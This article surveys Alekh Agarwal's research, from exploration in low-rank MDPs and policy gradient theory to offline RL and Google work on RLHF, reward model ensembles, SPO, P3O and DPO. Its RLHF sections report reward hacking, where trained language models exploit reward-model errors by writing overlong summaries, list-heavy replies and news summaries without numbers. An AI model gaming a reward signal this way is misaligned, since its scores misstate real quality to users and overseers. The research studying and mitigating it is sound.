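Here φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers, the features of the state and action, and μ(x′) is a list of d numbers for the next state. The brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the simplest case, φ gives the probabilities of d hidden outcomes, and each hidden outcome has its own distribution over next states. The general form also allows negative numbers, so it can describe some processes with about n² features that would need exponentially many hidden outcomes, as a function of n, in the simplest case.

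Earlier algorithms could explore such a process efficiently if someone supplied φ. Learning φ is harder because the learner can't find good features without varied data, and it can't easily collect varied data without good features. FLAMBE alternates between the two:

1. It runs its current exploratory policy, which at first takes random actions, and records the transitions.
2. It fits φ and μ to all the transitions so far, choosing the pair that makes them most probable.
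3. Inside the fitted model, without any new trials, it searches for policies that reach combinations of features that the earlier policies missed. These policies collect the data for the next round.

This process does not use rewards. The final model predicts the next state accurately under every policy, so one can choose a reward afterwards and plan for it without collecting more data.

The drawback is a very large sample bound, of order H²²K⁹d⁷/ε¹⁰ times a logarithm of the number of candidate features. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 1,024, compared with 4 for OLIVE, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by about 4 million. A version that requires the features to be probabilities has a milder bound, of order H¹¹K⁵/ε³ times the fifth power of the number of hidden outcomes. Both bounds prove that the number of trials grows polynomially, but they can't be used to estimate how many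 a real system would need.

The claim of efficient computation also depends on two subroutines, one that finds the most probable φ and μ and one that draws samples from the fitted model. Neural networks can approximate both, but without a guarantee of success.

A more basic assumption is that the candidate set contains the true φ and μ. Nobody can verify this in a real application, because the true features are unknown. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the theory can't simply drop the assumption by constructing processes with M states and only two features in which a learner without such a candidate set needs a number of trials proportional to M.

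Fitting μ is itself difficult because it requires modeling the whole next observation, down to every pixel of an image. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (2021), by Modi, Chen and colleagues including Agarwal, removed that requirement. Its method looks for features from which a linear formula can predict quantities such as the value of the next state, by minimizing the worst prediction error over a set of such quantities. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024, according to DBLP.

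Other researchers were still working on the problem in 2023. That year, *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* called the understanding of efficient algorithms for low-rank MDPs "surprisingly limited" and listed the need to model μ as one of the strong assumptions of FLAMBE and related algorithms. It sought efficient methods that need to learn only φ.

### Why policy gradients work

OLIVE and FLAMBE were new algorithms that few people could use. Policy gradient methods, by contrast, were popular and effective but had little theory behind them. These methods repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters by a small step in the direction that raises the expected total reward.

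The guarantees for convex problems from Agarwal's doctoral work don't carry over to policy gradient methods, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the parameters. The standard result was only that the slope eventually approaches zero, which can happen at a bad policy. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Agarwal, Kakade, Jason Lee of Princeton and Gaurav Mahajan of the University of California, San Diego, set out to prove when these methods reach the best policy and how fast.

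They gave an example in which a plain gradient is badly misleading. In a long chain of states, only one of four actions leads toward a reward at the far end. If the chain has about 600 states and a policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in each, the policy earns at least 75 units less than the best one, yet the gradient's magnitude is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹. A program following the gradient would stop as if it had found the best policy. Algorithms designed for exploration solve such chains in a reasonable number of trials, so the difficulty comes from relying on the gradient.

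The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, behaves much better. It uses each action's advantage, A, which is how much more total reward the action brings than the policy's average choice in the same state. If the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, the update is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η·A/(1−γ)),

where η is the step size. Suppose a policy chooses evenly between two actions, and the exponent is 0.7 for one and −0.7 for the other. After one update the probabilities are about 80% and 20%. A plain gradient also scales each change by how often the policy visits the state, so rarely visited states hardly improve. The natural gradient cancels that factor.

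Starting from a policy that chooses uniformly, and with a large enough step size, the shortfall from the best total reward after T updates is at most

2/((1−γ)²T).

For γ = 0.9 and a shortfall of 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum of 10, this gives T = 2/(0.01 × 0.1) = 2,000 updates, regardless of the number of states and actions. Ignoring constants, the corresponding guarantee for plain gradient ascent on the probabilities requires at least 100 million updates multiplied by the number of states and the number of actions, and more if the starting states poorly match those that the best policy visits.

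The proof uses limits on the distance between the starting policy and the best policy and on the total improvement still available. Together, these limits bound the sum of the shortfalls over all T updates by a fixed number, so the average shortfall falls as 1/T. No update makes the policy worse, so the last policy is at least as good as the average.

The count of 2,000 updates excludes the work of estimating the advantages, which the theorem assumes are known exactly. In the long chain, a learner that starts with random actions would almost never reach the reward, so its estimates of the advantages would all be zero.

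Agarwal and colleagues also analyzed policies that use features instead of a table. The guaranteed rate is then 1/√T, and two kinds of error remain. The first comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grows. The second arises because the learner fits its predictions to states that its own policy visits, while a better policy may visit others, so its size depends on how well the predictions transfer. To control the first error, the starting distribution must also give the learner enough experience of the features that the better policy would encounter. This is a form of coverage, the degree to which the data contains the situations and actions of a good policy.

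A year later, Agarwal, Mikael Henaff, Kakade and Wen Sun addressed the lack of exploration with *PC-PG*. It keeps previously learned policies and uses them to direct exploration to new states. The number of trials and the running time are provably polynomial for small tabular problems and for processes with known linear features.

### Offline learning and pessimism

Coverage matters most when the learner can't collect new data. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has to find a good policy using a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's past treatments, where trying things out would be dangerous or expensive. Swaminathan's CV lists two papers on learning from past data that he wrote with Agarwal, Yao Liu and Emma Brunskill in 2019 and 2020.

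Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients who received drug A, of whom 60% recovered, and two who received drug B, both of whom recovered. A program that compares only the average recovery rates will choose B for everyone. An online learner could correct a mistaken choice of B, because it would soon have results from more patients, but an offline learner has only the existing records. With many actions and long sequences of decisions, a program that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance.

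The remedy is pessimism. The learner judges each policy by a low estimate that is still compatible with the data and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Drug B's two recoveries are compatible with a recovery rate well below 60%, so the learner stays with A. A pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if the data contains little about other policies, but it can't discover a good treatment that nobody recorded.

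*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this principle into a practical algorithm, ATAC. Agarwal, who had moved to Google by then, wrote it with Ching-An Cheng of Microsoft Research, Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang, who was first author of the Bellman rank paper.

ATAC is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. An "actor" chooses a policy, and a "critic" evaluates it. Among the value functions that roughly fit the data, the critic picks the one that makes the actor's policy look worst compared with the policy that produced the data. The actor looks for the policy that does best under this evaluation.

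ATAC's "relative pessimism" is distinctive because it compares each new policy with the old one. If one plausible value function rates a new policy 10 points above the old one and another rates it 5 points below, the new policy counts as −5. Copying the old policy always counts as 0, so the actor departs from it only if every plausible value function favors the change. This protects the user from getting a worse system than the existing one, at least when there is enough data and the critic's set contains a good value function.

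The guarantees are for a theoretical version that assumes ideal subroutines for both players. The practical version trains neural networks for the actor and the critic at different speeds, with a modified loss that keeps the critic stable. It outperformed many of the leading offline algorithms on D4RL, a standard set of mostly simulated control benchmarks. The paper was a runner-up for the Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022.

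### The monograph

Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun brought much of this theory together in a free monograph, *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*. It covers the basic theory of Markov decision processes, then exploration, Bellman rank, policy gradients and learning from demonstrations, with proofs throughout. IIT Bombay describes it as a standard reference that many courses use.

He also presented the subject to theoretical computer scientists. The *FOCS 2020 tutorial on the Theoretical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Krishnamurthy and Langford, 2020) covered how much information a learner needs, how gradient methods behave, and how to discover hidden states behind complex observations. It also listed important problems that were still open.

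## Google Research since 2021: learning from human preferences, and the present role

Agarwal has worked at Google Research since 2021. IIT Bombay gives his title there as staff research scientist in an undated profile. In July 2026, Google Research still listed him on its Learning Theory team, without a job title. According to Google Research's *Learning theory*, the team studies why machine learning techniques work and uses the results to design algorithms that Google can deploy.

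His first papers there continued his work on the theory of reinforcement learning. Since late 2023, many of his papers have been about training language models on people's judgments. His main co-authors on these are Christoph Dann, Teodor Marinov and Rahul Kidambi at Google Research, and Jacob Eisenstein, Jonathan Berant and Adam Fisch at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Outside Google, he has worked with Gokul Swamy and Zhiwei Steven Wu of Carnegie Mellon University and Dhawal Gupta of the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

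### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats a language model as a policy. The prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The usual version has three steps:

1. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each response a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

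In step 2, the standard formula for the probability that people prefer a response with score r₂ to one with score r₁ is 1/(1 + e^−(r₂−r₁)). By this formula, about 73% of people prefer a response that scores one point higher, and about 95% prefer one that scores three points higher.

The reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but step 3 produces responses less and less like those in the set. This is the coverage problem of offline reinforcement learning again. The reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar responses, and training steers the language model toward the ones whose scores are too high, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

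The usual defense is a penalty on the new model's KL divergence from the starting model (the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities). The penalty does not depend on where the reward model is unreliable, so a strong penalty also blocks real improvements.

Best-of-n selection also uses a reward model, but without training the language model any further. The language model writes n responses, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest.

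Besides reward models, rewards can now come from programs that check mathematical answers and language models that grade responses against a list of criteria. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses preference reward models for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the response.

### Several reward models instead of one

Agarwal was one of four core contributors to *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which tested how far combining the scores of different reward models cancels their mistakes. Combining scores should cancel some mistakes if the models make different ones.

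They used T5, a Google language model, in three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size they pretrained five copies on general text, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, writing the next reply of a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors.

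On comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 models performed about equally well. The largest ones agreed with people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy, and 26% if they didn't. The model that did the picking gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.63 from models with the same pretrained copy and 2.35 from models with other copies. Models that share their pretraining therefore seem to share many of their errors.

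Eisenstein, Nagpal and their coauthors combined five models at a time, using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so each model could add its own constant to every score for a prompt, which would make a minimum or median across models meaningless. To prevent this, they added a small term in training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. The choice of rule mattered little, and the mean usually did about as well as any other.

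How much the models differed mattered more. The table shows how often the selected response beat a response from the starting model, using the largest reward models and the mean.

| Task | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The evaluator was a still larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the errors. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on this data. Its ratings also favored combined models over single ones, but they revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

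With reinforcement learning, separate pretraining helped most clearly when the penalty was weak. In one comparison on Reddit summaries, using medium-sized reward models, the team cut the penalty by two-thirds. The judge's average score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with one reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with five fine-tuning seeds, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with five pretraining seeds.

Some reward hacking remained even then. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but after training with the combined reward model, roughly 50% of the assistant's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. The news summaries, which the reward models scored for accuracy, became short and left out numbers.

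Combining reward models helps only where they disagree, and here they all made the same mistake. For example, people had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and every reward model extended that pattern to summaries far longer than the typical ones in the data, since changing the random seed does not remove a pattern that comes from the data.

Pretraining five models also takes a lot of compute, and researchers have since looked for combinations that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including reward models that share one network and differ only in their final layer. If shared pretraining leads to shared errors, these designs probably lose some of the protection.

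### Preferences that no score can represent

A reward model can also fail because no set of scores fits the preferences. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three responses. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit these preferences, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. A reward model will give the three responses nearly equal scores, and small errors in the data will decide which one the language model learns to give every time. Whichever response that is, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative to it.

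*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) borrows the "minimax winner" from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. A minimax winner is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins a third of the time with B and two thirds of the time with C, which averages to one half. The same holds against B and C. If a single score does explain everyone's preferences, the minimax winner is the policy with the highest score.

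One can find a minimax winner by training two policies to beat each other, but such training is often unstable, and two large models take up twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start out the same and follow the same learning rule will stay the same. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), repeats four steps:

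1. Draw several responses from the current policy.
2. Have people or a preference model compare them in pairs.
3. Give each response a reward equal to its win rate.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

If the policy in the example drifts toward A, C wins more comparisons, so C's reward rises and the policy shifts back.

The proof shows that if the learning rule's total regret after T rounds is Reg(T), the average of the T policies is within 2·Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner. This gap shrinks as 1/√T for standard learning rules, and roughly as 1/T if one policy clearly beats all others.

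The guarantee covers the average policy, but the latest policy can keep changing. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, where the preferences over directions formed a cycle, the robot's final position moved in full circles during training. The average was right, but stopping training at any one point would probably have produced a robot that favored one direction.

In a small test with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while the method with a reward model typically settled on one option. SPO also matched or beat the reward model on simulated control tasks where a true score determined every preference, which should have favored the reward model. But when the researchers reversed some preferences at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out such noise. None of these tests used a language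 model. SPO also takes more computation with language models, because it needs at least two responses to each prompt to compute a reward.

### Pessimism about preferences

A year later, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, applied such a game to language models and added the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning. The two ideas are hard to combine. Suppose people always prefer response 1 to response 2 in the data, which contains no comparisons with response 3. A pessimistic algorithm that uses scores gives response 3 a low score and avoids it. But in the game, the opponent may play response 3, and a pessimistic algorithm has to assume that it would win. The best defense is to play response 3 half the time as well, even though nobody knows whether it is any good.

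Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data covers well. They prove that the resulting policy at least ties with every well-covered policy, up to an error that depends on how much the data leaves uncertain.

Their practical algorithm, P3O, trains the language model and the preference model together. It keeps updating the preference model against the language model's current responses, but penalizes changes to the preference model's predictions on responses like those in the data. A response that is preferred only because of an error in the preference model therefore soon loses its advantage.

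They tested P3O on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter language model and on assistant replies with an 8-billion-parameter one. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to judge the results. On summaries, P3O won 63% to 66% of comparisons against each of three methods without pessimism. Its summaries stayed about as long as the ones people had preferred, while those from the other three methods grew longer. P3O also had a larger KL divergence from the starting model than one of the three methods, which suggests that KL divergence is a poor measure of reward hacking.

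On assistant replies, one of the three, Nash-EMA, beat P3O 67% of the time. Nash-EMA's replies were 40% to 50% longer, and more than half of them were lists. But P3O won clearly when the researchers told Gemini, the judge, to value brevity as well as helpfulness.

These experiments support pessimism in general more than they support the paper's new restriction on the opponent. The team tested that restriction only on small problems with three responses. They turned it off for both language tasks because the starting model already resembled the source of the data.

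Other groups have also found that pessimism helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a language model on a pessimistic reward model with no KL penalty and avoided reward hacking. This training found good policies far from the starting model, which the penalty would have ruled out. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a form of pessimism improves best-of-n selection, but only in a deliberately simplified setting.

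### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of responses. They need less computation because the model doesn't have to write new responses during training. But researchers had found that the results often collapse if training goes on too long. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov analyzed why in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (ICML 2025).

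For each pair, these methods compute a margin

z = log(π(preferred)/μ(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/μ(rejected)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and μ is a baseline, usually the probability under the starting model. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, z is log 4, or about 1.4. DPO minimizes the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−βz)), where β is a setting that controls the scale. A related method, IPO, minimizes a squared loss, which they wrote as (βz − 1)².

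The analysis compares the trained model with the policy that minimizes the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO, if people's preferences follow the standard formula, this is the policy that best trades reward against distance from the starting model. It is a modest benchmark, since methods of this kind can't in general reach the minimax winner. Under the paper's assumptions, the KL divergence between the benchmark and the trained model is at most

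√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)·(Cε/c).

Here ε is how far the model's expected loss is above the benchmark's, and R limits the size of the margins. C measures coverage and is large if the benchmark policy favors responses that are poorly represented in the data. Changing the loss function can't make up for missing data, so the paper suggests designing data collection more carefully before training.

The curvature of the loss, c, explains the difference between DPO and IPO. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the margin grows but never stops falling, so training keeps pushing the margin up. This makes c tiny and R large, and both weaken the guarantee. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere and rises again once the margin passes its target. The baseline μ does not appear in the bound, but it affects the benchmark. Without a baseline, the benchmark ignores how likely a response is under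 the starting model.

The experiment trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit summaries, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it reached a higher peak at about the same time and stayed there. Using the starting model as the baseline gave a small but consistent improvement with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the comparison showed little about the baseline's effect because both versions had collapsed.

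By the end of training, the logistic loss had an average margin of about 73 and a curvature of about 0.0007, compared with about 5 and 2 for the squared loss. The logistic loss produced its large margins by making both responses much less likely, especially the rejected one, so the model's probability moved to responses outside the data.

This matches the direction the theory predicts, but with R = 73 the factor e^R is about 10³², so the bound is too loose to show how good the model is. The test also covered only one task and one model size.

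One remedy is to reintroduce a reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), which Agarwal wrote with Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, presents a pessimistic approach that considers a set of plausible reward functions. According to Gupta and colleagues, this approach doesn't require computing the worst case separately for certain sets. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) also add pessimism to DPO, for sparse, noisy and uneven data, and obtain their policy by fine-tuning an existing DPO model.

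### Rewards for reasoning, and other recent work

When a problem takes many steps, a reward for the final answer doesn't show which step was wrong. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues including Agarwal, rewards each step by how much it changes the chance of a correct final answer. If a step raises that chance from 40% to 60%, its reward is 0.2. The chance is how often a separate model, the "prover," succeeds when it continues the solution. Using these rewards to search over possible solutions was more than 8% more accurate than scoring only final answers, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient with computation.

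DBLP also lists Agarwal as a co-author of *Conditional Language Policy* (2024), a framework for fine-tuning a language model toward several goals at once in a way that users can steer. One of his papers from February 2025 is about choosing the mixture of data for pretraining. In another from that month, he returns to contextual bandits, for cases where a few rewards are extremely large. According to Google Research, the method's regret grows only logarithmically with the largest possible reward, while the regret of most earlier methods grows polynomially.

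### Service and honors

Agarwal was a program co-chair of NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine learning conferences. IIT Bombay lists him on the editorial boards of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. With Alexander Goldberg, Nihar Shah and others, he wrote *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), which reports a randomized controlled trial and other experiments on whether people can judge the quality of reviews.

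IIT Bombay presented him with its Young Alumni Achiever Award on March 7, 2024.
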